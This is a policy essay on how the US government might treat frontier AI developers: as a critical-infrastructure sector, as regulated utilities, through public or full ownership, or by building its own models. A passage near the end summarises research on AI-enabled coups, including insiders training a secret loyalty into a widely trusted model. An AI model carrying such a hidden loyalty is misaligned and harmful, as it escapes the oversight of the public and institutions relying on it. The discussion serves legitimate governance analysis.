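In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to designate AI as its own critical-infrastructure sector. The sector would consist of organisations, facilities and technologies whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It would include models and their weights, data centres, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It would also include generators on data-centre sites, but the wider grid would stay in the energy sector.

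The proposal applies four tests that CISA has suggested for any new sector. The sector's members must provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must manage its risks poorly, and it must stand to gain from coordination with the government.

Much of the argument for the second test concerns concentration. Suppose ten hospitals each rely on a different model, and each model fails independently on one day in a hundred. On average, one hospital loses its model every ten days, and the other nine can take its patients. If all ten rely on the same model, each hospital still loses it on one day in a hundred, but they all lose it on the same day.

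Americans for Responsible Innovation uses an incident from July 2025 to illustrate how a fault could spread. An attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. The incident shows the long-standing danger of automatically trusting popular software, but it is weaker evidence of the risk from many products sharing one underlying model. Another of the group's examples is more specific to AI. Data centres cluster in a few regions, and if protective equipment disconnected all those in one region during a grid disturbance, the sudden drop in demand could destabilise the region's power supply.

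Designation wouldn't make AI less concentrated. The ten hospitals would still share one model, although officials might at least find out that they did. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) addresses the hospitals' side of the problem. It compares the spread of AI in essential services with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and predicts that safeguards will cost far more once AI has replaced the staff who could have stepped in. That is a reason to regulate how a water company uses a model, whatever the developer's status.

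CISA had suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as sectors, but President Biden added neither in 2024, and the reasons are a problem for the proposal to add AI. Officials explained that space was already too much a part of other sectors for a separate one to make much sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no existing regulator is equal to AI's risks, and that dangers such as the theft of model weights have no parallel in other sectors. This answers the bioeconomy objection well but the space objection less well, because the group's own evidence shows that AI is used across banking, energy, medicine and defence.

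### Objections from former officials

The group's written recommendations call for a lead agency for AI. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report with Terrence Kelly, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice because it is already the lead agency for eight sectors and is used to problems that span industries.

Hayden predicted that federal agencies would fight over which of them should lead a new AI sector, as he had seen happen in the attempt to create a space sector. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy under Trump, and the others would have to accept one agency's leadership. He also thought that an existing sector, such as information technology, might cover frontier models.

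Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, doubted that AI would benefit much from simply being added to the list of critical-infrastructure sectors. He said the existing sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". The Congressional Research Service also found that some partnerships attracted little interest while others produced active communities. But Hayden and Kolasky both expect leading AI companies to receive critical-infrastructure status eventually, and their disagreement with the proposal is mainly about how to arrange it.

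The sector system was also weakened in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the legal framework under which companies in each sector met officials privately and gave them joint advice. According to Smart Cities Dive, several industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. An AI sector created that spring would have had a lead agency but no protected forum for talking to it.

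### Adding companies one at a time

The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on 1 July 2026 and lasts for at least two years. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, by a former CISA employee, describes four kinds of council: those for a single sector, for threats that cross sectors, for industries that don't fit the sector list, and for a region. CISA could therefore set up a council on AI threats without waiting for the president to create an AI sector.

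Hayden said that ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. This power seems to cover only council membership, since HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, an analysis by another former CISA official, describes authority over who sits on the councils, including the power to appoint extra participants. A seat would let a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic join the discussion, but it wouldn't make the developer's systems critical infrastructure in law or oblige the company to do what the council recommends.

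The director's control over membership could also cause problems. Sectors largely chose their own representatives under the old system, but the director can now approve or remove any of them. An AI company in a public quarrel with the administration might reasonably fear losing its seat. The councils can meet in private because the department exempted them from the law on open advisory meetings, as CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported. But Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the old framework's liability protections, which had made companies more willing to share information. Fixler (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also worries that companies with few staff may have to attend several councils that do the same work.

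### What the administration has decided

By early December 2026 the administration had not announced a critical-infrastructure sector for AI, and CISA, the agency Maksimov wanted to lead one, doubted that AI is itself critical infrastructure. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as a capability that critical infrastructure makes possible. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he says that the things AI depends on, such as data centres and communications, "are probably critical".

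His distinction would protect the buildings and cables but could leave out the model weights. It also doesn't follow from the legal definition, which depends on how much harm a loss would do. Electricity is also generated by other assets, and it is still considered critical. A better reason to hesitate over calling AI critical is that many users could still switch to another model or go back to working by hand. This varies by user and may become less true.

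CISA is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the systems that an enemy would most want to hit. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes how the agency picked about 100 companies for its first round of talks. A government working group listed the companies whose functions mattered most. CISA compared that list with five or six years of intelligence on what hostile hackers seemed to value, and chose the companies that appeared in both. Andersen gave the example of a port, where CISA would also have to talk to the companies that supply its power and communications. He didn't name the companies chosen, so it isn't public whether any AI developer is among them.

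The US government has struggled before to choose which individual assets to list as critical. Its first national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, some of them petting zoos. A later priority list had only 1,404 assets in 2021, but CISA itself told auditors that the results were of little use. Comparing the list with intelligence may help, but intelligence about past targets will lead officials to rank ports and power lines above AI, which few utilities used five years ago.

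The White House has built separate channels for AI. In July it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In October Trump's new AI task force began work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). CISA had no part in the project (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026), and experts later warned that without it the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report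 attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset*, 2026). The group and the task force provide some of what a critical-infrastructure sector would offer, but a later president could easily dissolve them.

### Utility duties applied to a frontier developer

Utility regulation would need an act of Congress, and it would bind developers whether or not they wanted help. Governments have traditionally used it where a service is essential and a few large suppliers are likely to dominate. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposes it for AI alongside government-built models. The paper recommends equal treatment of customers, separation of business lines, and limits on foreign ownership. Utility law also includes duties to serve, price controls, and rules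 about leaving the business.

**A duty to serve** requires a utility to accept any customer who will pay and meet reasonable conditions. Suppose a city's ambulance service uses a developer's model to help dispatch crews, and the developer wants to stop serving small public customers. Under this duty, it would have to keep supplying the city. The duty would be less useful to a customer who can't connect the model to its own data, because a utility normally has to supply only the service it offers.

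**Equal treatment** rules forbid a supplier to favour some customers over others in access or price. Anthropic first offered Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, to selected partners. Under such a rule, a rural water company could demand the same access as a large bank. Giving everyone access to a powerful hacking tool would be reckless, so the rule would have to let Anthropic refuse customers who fail published security standards, provided that it held everyone to the same standards. Even that would be hard to reconcile with Trump's June order, which allows the government to help a developer choose its first "trusted partners".

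**Separation** keeps the owner of an essential facility out of the businesses that depend on it. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the law that barred railways from owning the coal they carried, because a railway with its own coal would have overcharged rival mines. They would put similar barriers between chip makers, cloud companies and model developers. Google is all three, so it might have to sell Gemini or stop renting out computers to Gemini's competitors. A strict version could also stop Amazon from investing in Anthropic while supplying it with chips. Smaller developers might then get a fairer chance at scarce chips, but Anthropic would have to find billions of dollars elsewhere. Separation wouldn't stop the Pentagon's main and backup models from sharing a data centre.

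**Price regulation** often lets a utility recover its costs and earn a fair return on what it has invested:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × investment not yet recovered)

Under rate-of-return regulation, the owner of a $10 billion power station with a 20-year life and an allowed return of 8 per cent may charge customers $500 million for depreciation and $800 million in profit in the first year, on top of operating costs. A model that costs the same to train but stays competitive for only one year would have to bring in $10.8 billion in that year. If the regulator assumed a life of two years and a rival's model made it obsolete after one, the developer would be $5 billion short. A company could also increase its allowed profit by spending more on data centres, so it would have little reason to find a cheaper way to train.

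Congress could adopt a narrower rule to address the price increases that governments fear most, by limiting how much a developer may raise an agency's price at renewal. The developer might respond by charging more at the start or by quietly supplying a cheaper version of the model, so the agency would need to keep testing what it received.

**Continuity rules** stop a utility from abruptly ending a service. American telephone companies, for example, have long needed federal permission to discontinue one. Under similar rules, an AI developer might have to give a year's notice, set aside enough money to run its current model for that year, and name a company that could take over if it went bankrupt. Kalash's proposal to place essential material with a third party would help the successor, but it would also create another copy of the weights to guard. The plan would also have to bind the cloud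 company, because Anthropic's successor could do little with Claude's weights if Amazon had already rented the chips to another customer.

Sitaraman and Pascal favour limits on foreign ownership, which would address a different kind of dependence. Congress could require Americans to own most of a developer's shares and hold all its board seats. This would reduce foreign influence, but also the capital available to the developer.

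### A product that changes every few months

Utility commissions often take most of a year to decide electricity price cases, so by the time a commission had decided a fair price for one AI model, customers might be using the next. Price and quality are also harder to separate than for electricity, because a newer model may cost twice as much per answer but need a quarter as many attempts.

Other duties depend much less on the model version. A rule requiring a developer to give notice before withdrawing a model, or to apply the same access standards to every hospital, would not need revision when a new model appeared. The layers below the model also change more slowly. A data centre lasts for many years, and Sitaraman and Pascal describe chips and the machines that make them as monopolies or close to it. The military found several alternatives to Claude, but all of them needed advanced chips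 and a large cloud. Utility rules therefore fit computing power better than they fit models.

Critics fear that regulation of any layer would help China. Sitaraman and Pascal quote James Lewis, a national security analyst, who saw no evidence that monopolies were holding back American innovation and thought breaking up large technology companies was too risky during a conflict with China. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Chinese companies would replace any American giants the government broke up.

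Sitaraman and Pascal answer that companies without competition or regulation abuse their power and stop innovating, and that their interests often differ from the country's. Many of these companies do business in China or depend on it for manufacturing. Defenders of large companies point to AT&T, whose Bell Labs produced famous inventions, but Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a regulated monopoly. The example supports both sides, because regulated profits paid for Bell Labs, but regulators also let AT&T forbid customers to attach other companies' equipment to its network until 1968. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that some scholars would prefer to split up dominant companies because they think competition produces more innovation than a regulated monopoly.

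Sitaraman and Pascal's claim about stagnation also poorly describes frontier models in 2026, when a few large developers were replacing their products every few months. Rules should not assume that the leaders have stopped competing. The point about conflicting interests has held up better. Sitaraman and Pascal worried in 2024 that one supplier could obstruct American policy, as they thought Elon Musk had done by withholding Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. Two years later the Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic.

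### Whether a duty to serve would override a usage policy

Equal treatment alone probably wouldn't have settled that dispute, because Anthropic's two bans already applied to every customer and its other terms were looser for the military than for the public.

A duty to serve might go further, depending on its wording. If Congress required developers to supply "the service they offer", Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was part of that service. But under a requirement to supply models "for any lawful purpose", the policy could no longer bar lawful uses. The law would then extend the Pentagon's preferred contract clause to every customer, including companies and foreign buyers whose lawful uses might alarm the Pentagon.

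Under a more moderate wording, a regulator would decide which conditions were reasonable. A power company can refuse to connect dangerous wiring, but its directors can't cut off a gun factory because they dislike guns. By that standard, Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would have a fair chance of surviving as long as the company could show Claude was too unreliable for the task. The surveillance ban would be harder to defend because it concerns the customer's purpose rather than the product's safety. Anthropic would instead have to persuade Congress to restrict the surveillance.

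Utility regulation would at least make the argument over terms public. Utilities commonly file their terms with a regulator, which can hear objections before approving them. A developer's usage policy would similarly become a public document that applied to everyone until the regulator changed it. Much would depend on the regulator's independence, because a president who could dismiss its members at will could use them to win a dispute that the Pentagon was losing in negotiations.

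Even if the government succeeded in imposing a duty to serve, the model might still refuse some of its requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had access to Claude, but Claude refused some of its prompts. A duty to serve entitles a customer only to the existing model. To change the model's behavior, the government would still have to order the developer to retrain it.

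## Public shares and government takeover

A regulator can make a developer keep serving its customers, but only an owner can direct its staff to build a different model. Most of the ownership proposals of 2026 wouldn't give the state that power. People use "nationalisation" to mean a passive share that pays the public, a share with votes, or full control. Only full control would let officials simply order the developer to retrain a model.

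### What an owner can decide

| Kind of ownership | Military use | Safety | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive share | No say; the company's usage policy stands | No say beyond existing law | No say; the company can still refuse or withdraw |
| Share with votes | Can help elect directors who would change the policy | Can help replace managers, or block a merger | Can help elect directors who would keep serving the government |
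| Full control | Sets the policy and can order retraining | Decides what to train, test and release | Decides who gets the model, within the limits of its chips and staff |

The US government's share in Intel is close to passive. In August 2025 it took 10 per cent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, according to Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?*. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and no special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. So the Pentagon can't use the share to tell Intel which chips to make or whom to supply. The deal gives the government real leverage only through a side agreement, which lets it buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. Two weeks before the deal, when the government did not yet own a share, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive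 resign, but the chief executive kept the job.

U.S. Steel is the opposite case. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* recounts that when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the administration demanded a "golden share" as a condition of the merger. The golden share gives the public no part of the profits, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer might let the government veto a plan to stop serving the military or to move the model weights overseas. The government would get a few specific powers for little money, but the company would still decide everything not on the veto list.

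Ordinary voting shares work more slowly. Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the managers. If the state had held half the votes in Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon would have had to persuade whoever cast those votes, wait for a change of directors, and hope that the new ones dropped the two bans. Half the votes can block a proposal but can't pass one without other votes. A company can also reserve the decisive votes for a separate class of share. Anthropic's founders set up the company so that an independent trust would choose most of its directors.

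### The proposals and where they stand

The idea of a passive share in AI companies came partly from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it to the administration in 2025, according to Quartz. AI companies would donate shares to the government, and a public wealth fund would pass the returns to citizens. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the plan called for 5 per cent of each leading AI company, a figure Moon (2026) repeats in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. OpenAI can't deliver that by itself, because its rivals would have to give up shares too.

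Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit, which could explain why a company would offer to give away tens of billions of dollars. If so, they would be paying for the government's goodwill, making the gift less generous and the arrangement less passive than it looks.

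Trump welcomed the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that the public could become partners "in this revolution". His reported remarks included no percentage, price or voting rights. He was still exploring the idea on 22 June, according to Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, points out that no legal mechanism exists for it. The administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate in Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. It had bargaining power in the best-known cases. It paid for its Intel shares with federal grants that Intel was already expecting, and it could have blocked the sale of U.S. Steel. It has no comparable grants to withhold from Anthropic.

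Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, published a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of the largest AI companies. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Companies would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. It would do this for every class of share, which would give the state half the votes whatever the company's share structure.

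A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The commission would vote the shares and put representatives on each company's board. These representatives would have to pursue the commission's goals even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

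The American Action Forum's list of goals includes worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, but not national defence. A commission that interpreted "public safety" to include protection from surveillance might well have supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, which would have put the state on both sides of the dispute. Whether public ownership would end the military's arguments with AI companies over usage policies could therefore depend on which public body held the shares.

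The bill would also give companies such as Google 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, which is very little time for a company of Google's size. Altman met Sanders in June and supported the general principle but not the 50 per cent figure.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call for full government control of the two companies, but only if investors give up on them first. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free models that are nearly as good. If the companies collapse, the government would take them over and split them in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The government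 would pay researchers on a scale like the civil service's and give executives and investors no generous payouts.

None of these proposals was close to taking effect by late 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and the bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it in a Democratic Congress and win over a president who likes public shares but has never endorsed taking half. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, says Trump can't set up a wealth fund by executive order. In November Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock in a private placement to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but none to the government. Investors paid more than $81 billion for Anthropic's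 shares in its stock market listing, the reverse of what Schneier and Sanders were preparing for.

### What half of two companies costs

In June 2026, half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI were together worth about $900 billion. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI was worth about $850 billion.

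Anthropic's share price rose on its first day of trading. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, or about $2 trillion for the company (Reuters, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed at $97. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.3 trillion at the closing price.

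The two totals apparently count different shares, which would explain why the higher share price comes with the lower total. The $1.5 trillion figure is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), so it includes shares that employees and others may receive later. On that basis, $97 a share values Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

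| | June 2026 | After Anthropic's first day of trading |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Anthropic | $480 billion | $650 billion to $875 billion |
| Half of OpenAI | $425 billion | $425 billion (June value; it has no public share price) |
| Together | About $900 billion | About $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion |

Who pays this depends on how the government gets the shares. If it bought half of the existing shares, the Treasury would pay the current holders, probably at a higher price once they knew it was buying. If it bought new shares, it would need as many as already exist to own half the company. Half of Anthropic alone would then cost $1.3 trillion or more, though the company would keep the money. Under the senator's bill, the Treasury would pay nothing, and the existing shareholders would lose half of what they own.

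The bill would also take half of all later investment. A company that issued more shares would have to give the fund an equal number, to keep the public's share at 50 per cent. If investors put in $100 billion, the fund would own half of the added value without having contributed anything. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November, counting the private placement. Under the bill, investors would have paid much less for the same shares, if they had bought them at all. For a company that has to keep buying chips, this requirement could do more damage than the original tax.

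The promised payments to citizens also look doubtful. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual dividend of 5 per cent would give everyone in America more than $1,000. At June prices, Anthropic and OpenAI would have supplied only about an eighth of the fund's value, so most would have to come from other companies, presumably chip makers and cloud providers. To pay 5 per cent on a value of $1.3 trillion, Anthropic would have to distribute $65 billion a year to all its shareholders. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, and it spent slightly more than it earned. The fund could sell shares to raise the cash, but would lose votes by doing so.

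Donating 5 per cent of the companies' shares would be easier to arrange but would pay the public very little. A 5 per cent stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth roughly $108 billion in total, and paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each American about $16.

An owner would acquire Anthropic's obligations as well as its profits. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's November filing disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). Together these equal more than 15 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, although they are spread over many years and revenue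 has been growing fast.

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, a kind of debt that holders can exchange for shares. Its operating loss, which is closer to what a public owner would have to cover, was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A government that bought Anthropic in late 2026 wouldn't have had to rescue it, but would have been betting a very large sum that demand for Claude would keep growing.

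### Compensation, and seizure by order

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts usually measure that by market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. At the prices above, full control of both companies would cost $2.2 trillion to $2.6 trillion, roughly twice the $1.15 trillion in the proposed defence bill for 2027. Courts generally try to disregard changes in value caused by the government's own project, so officials shouldn't be able to scare investors and then pay the lower price. That principle is much harder to apply to shares that move daily on policy rumours.

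Taking only the weights would still raise the question of compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Anthropic would keep its own copy of the model, so the dispute would be over how much value it had lost. The loss might be small if the government's copy stayed on a classified network, and enormous if the government gave it to competitors.

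Sanders's bill calls its levy an excise tax, and courts seldom treat a tax as a taking. The companies would probably argue that a demand for half their stock is still a taking. They could also argue that the levy is a direct tax, which the Constitution generally requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Nobody can be confident how a court would rule on a tax this unusual.

A president who tried a takeover without Congress would face the precedent set by the steel seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this without Congress, which in 1947 had rejected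 seizure as a way to settle strikes. The government gave the mills back, and the workers struck for about seven weeks.

Existing statutes give a president little power to take over an AI company. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property for defence, with payment, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A surviving section of the 1948 Selective Service Act comes closer, because it lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Its wording covers articles, materials, plants and mines, so lawyers would dispute whether a president could use it to obtain an AI model, especially one that millions of civilians also use.

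Takeovers that Congress had authorised went better for the government. A 1916 law let the president take control of transport in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it on the railways in December 1917. Congress promised the owners their average operating income from the three previous years. The government returned the railways in March 1920, having lost more than $1 billion. Basing compensation on past income suited an old industry with steady earnings. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times the figure a year earlier, so an average of its past income would be far below what investors think the company is worth.

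Even a short seizure can leave the government owing compensation. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to stop a strike and held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for about five months. The Supreme Court later ruled that this was a taking, and the government had to pay $2,241.46 for the losses its control had caused. If the government seized a frontier developer, the developer could claim compensation for every large customer that moved to a rival during the seizure.

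These precedents also make a takeover look more reversible than it would be for AI. The government could not keep running a railway after returning it, but it could still run a returned AI company's models if it kept a copy of the weights.

### The state as owner and regulator

DeHaven mainly objects that a government with a stake in AI companies can't regulate them neutrally: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." Senator Elizabeth Warren likewise argues that once the government profits from OpenAI or Anthropic, it has a reason to be lenient with them on safety rules.

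This temptation grows with the size of the share. Suppose that a new testing requirement would lower Anthropic's value by a tenth, or $130 billion. A fund with 5 per cent would lose $6.5 billion on paper, and a fund with half would lose $65 billion. A state has a reason for caution that a private shareholder lacks, because an accident would harm its citizens. But the fund's managers would see the share price fall the same day, and no accounts would show the benefit of preventing an accident.

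Holding the shares in a separate fund, as Kalash proposes, would help if the government had only a passive stake. It would do little if the government had full control, because the president would be ultimately responsible for both the company and its regulator. An outside regulator with its own legal powers might still work, as it does for some publicly owned power companies.

Ownership also affects competition. A state that held shares in only one developer would have a reason to favour it in contracts. Holding shares in all of them would remove that bias, but the state would then gain if they all stopped cutting prices. The American Action Forum calls common ownership of rivals "generally illegal", which overstates the law, since index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. The Forum makes a better, narrower point that federal law forbids one person to sit on the boards of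 two competitors, while the senator's bill would put people with identical instructions on all the developers' boards.

Public shares might make foreign customers distrust a developer. The United States has warned its allies for years that Huawei is too close to the Chinese government to trust. Quartz points out that those allies could say the same about an American developer partly owned by Washington. Even a passive stake could raise that suspicion, since outsiders can't easily check how passive it is.

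### Bailouts

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That is fair if the government buys new shares from a company that can't raise money elsewhere, but a donated share gives the company no cash. Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses rather than the federal government. The government would not lose a purchase price, because it would pay nothing for the shares. But if every voter received a yearly cheque from the fund, politicians would face great pressure to support the companies whenever the cheque was about to shrink.

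Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over the companies without rescuing their investors, and bankruptcy law could make this fairly cheap. A bankrupt company can usually abandon contracts it no longer wants, so the government could buy the weights and hire the staff without taking on all of a failed company's commitments. It would then be the suppliers who asked for help, because nobody would be paying for their data centres. The government would still need many of those data centres to run the models.

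A government can own most of a company and barely use its power, as the US did after rescuing General Motors in 2009. The Treasury ended up with about 61 per cent, left most business decisions to the managers, sold its last shares in 2013 and lost roughly $11 billion. The outcome is worse in jhallard's scenario for an AI company, where the government guarantees the company's computing contracts and demands board seats and more classified work in return. Security clearances then prevent some staff from talking to others, and development slows to the pace of an arms manufacturer. A frontier developer would find a slow year much harder to survive than General Motors would.

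### Who would stay

The three kinds of ownership would affect staff differently. A donation of 5 per cent would cost an employee with $4 million in shares about $200,000, and few would probably resign over it. Sanders's tax would cost the same employee about $2 million. In a full takeover with compensation, the employee would receive the $4 million in cash. That would be fair, but it would also make it easier to leave.

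Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave, and say that anyone dissatisfied with civil-service pay can work for the remaining private companies if they still pay more. Most federal civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, whereas jhallard estimates that one of the very best AI researchers may earn 50 times as much as one who is better than most. If only one company had failed, its competitors would hire the people the government most wanted to keep. The plan is more realistic in the industry-wide crash that Schneier and Sanders mostly have in mind, because researchers would have fewer places to go.

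Pay alone wouldn't determine whether researchers would work for a government lab. Meta offered researchers from rival companies tens of millions of dollars but, according to jhallard, still hadn't returned to the frontier by early 2026. Some people who would refuse to work for the Pentagon might be glad to work for a public laboratory with a civilian purpose, even at a lower salary.

### Power in one government's hands

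David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded to Sanders by warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system. Two papers from the research organisation Forethought develop this kind of concern. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single centralised project with several competing ones. Centralising could end the race between Western companies but might make China race harder. Hadshar and Davidson find the overall balance, including the effect on security, very unclear, but they tentatively oppose centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power.

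*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how somebody might abuse that power. People who seize a state have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some soldiers and officials refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader might need far fewer people. The leader could make the systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Insiders could train a secret loyalty into a model that everyone else trusted. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

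Full government control of every leading developer would add a great deal to these dangers, because no independent company would be left to refuse an order or to build a model that could expose another model's faults. A passive public share would add almost nothing. Sanders's bill is closer to full control than its 50 per cent stake suggests, since one commission would cast half the votes in all the large AI companies. Congress would choose the list of candidates, but the commission's independence would depend heavily on whether a president could dismiss its members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several supposedly independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

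Leaving AI in private hands also has dangers. Senator Sanders complains that "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs" would decide the technology's future, and voters can't remove any of them. The coup paper includes company leaders among those who might seize power. An executive and a few engineers could plant a secret loyalty in a model, and the government might then install that model throughout the armed forces. A state that owned the company, or at least had inspectors inside it, would have a better chance of noticing the secret loyalty.

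Whether a company or a government owns the model matters less than how many people would have to cooperate to misuse it and who else could find out. By this standard, Anthropic's ownership of Claude Gov protects the public mainly because its staff can refuse to train the model for some purposes. If the state took over the company, it would need something to replace that check, such as inspectors who could test every version for hidden loyalties and reported to Congress instead of the president.

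## Building and running AI inside government

A state that wants AI under its own control can build its own capability instead of taking over an existing company. The scale can range from modest to enormous, and the table compares four versions. The delays are rough estimates because the US government has never trained a general-purpose frontier model.

| Version | What the state must build | Who would staff it | Likely delay behind commercial models | What the state controls |
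|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data and tests | Data stores, interfaces and secret test sets | A few hundred officials and specialists | None, since the models stay commercial | Its data, and the decision to accept or replace a model |
| Open-weight models on government machines | Secure servers, and tools to adapt the models | Several hundred engineers | Some months, and more on the hardest tasks | Its copy and the limits on use, but not the original training |
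| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Large computers and a research programme | The contractor's scientists | Little for specialised scientific models; probably a year or more for a general one | What the laboratory trains and who uses it |
| State or allied frontier project | Sites that draw a gigawatt or more, and a steady run of new models | Thousands of people, many from today's developers | Several years at first, then whatever the budget allows | Nearly everything except the supply of chips |

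### Owning the data and the tests

The cheapest way to build AI inside government leaves the models to companies. Toh and Mullins would start with the data the models use. For example, the Pentagon could keep its sensor feeds and reports in its own store, in documented formats, and let a platform such as Maven read them. Palantir could still supply officers' software, but the data would stay in the Pentagon's store if the contract ended. Toh and Mullins accept that the government would have to pay upfront costs and be less efficient while it built up expertise.

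Good tests take more work than they may seem to. For each important task, officials need realistic cases with known answers, and they must keep them secret so that no supplier can train a model on them. They also need many cases. Suppose the current model makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of intelligence summaries and its successor in 3 per cent. In 200 cases, officials would expect four serious mistakes from the current model and six from its successor, a difference that could easily be luck. In 5,000 cases they would expect 100 and 150, which is hard to explain by chance. If an analyst needs half an hour to prepare each case, preparing 5,000 for one task takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

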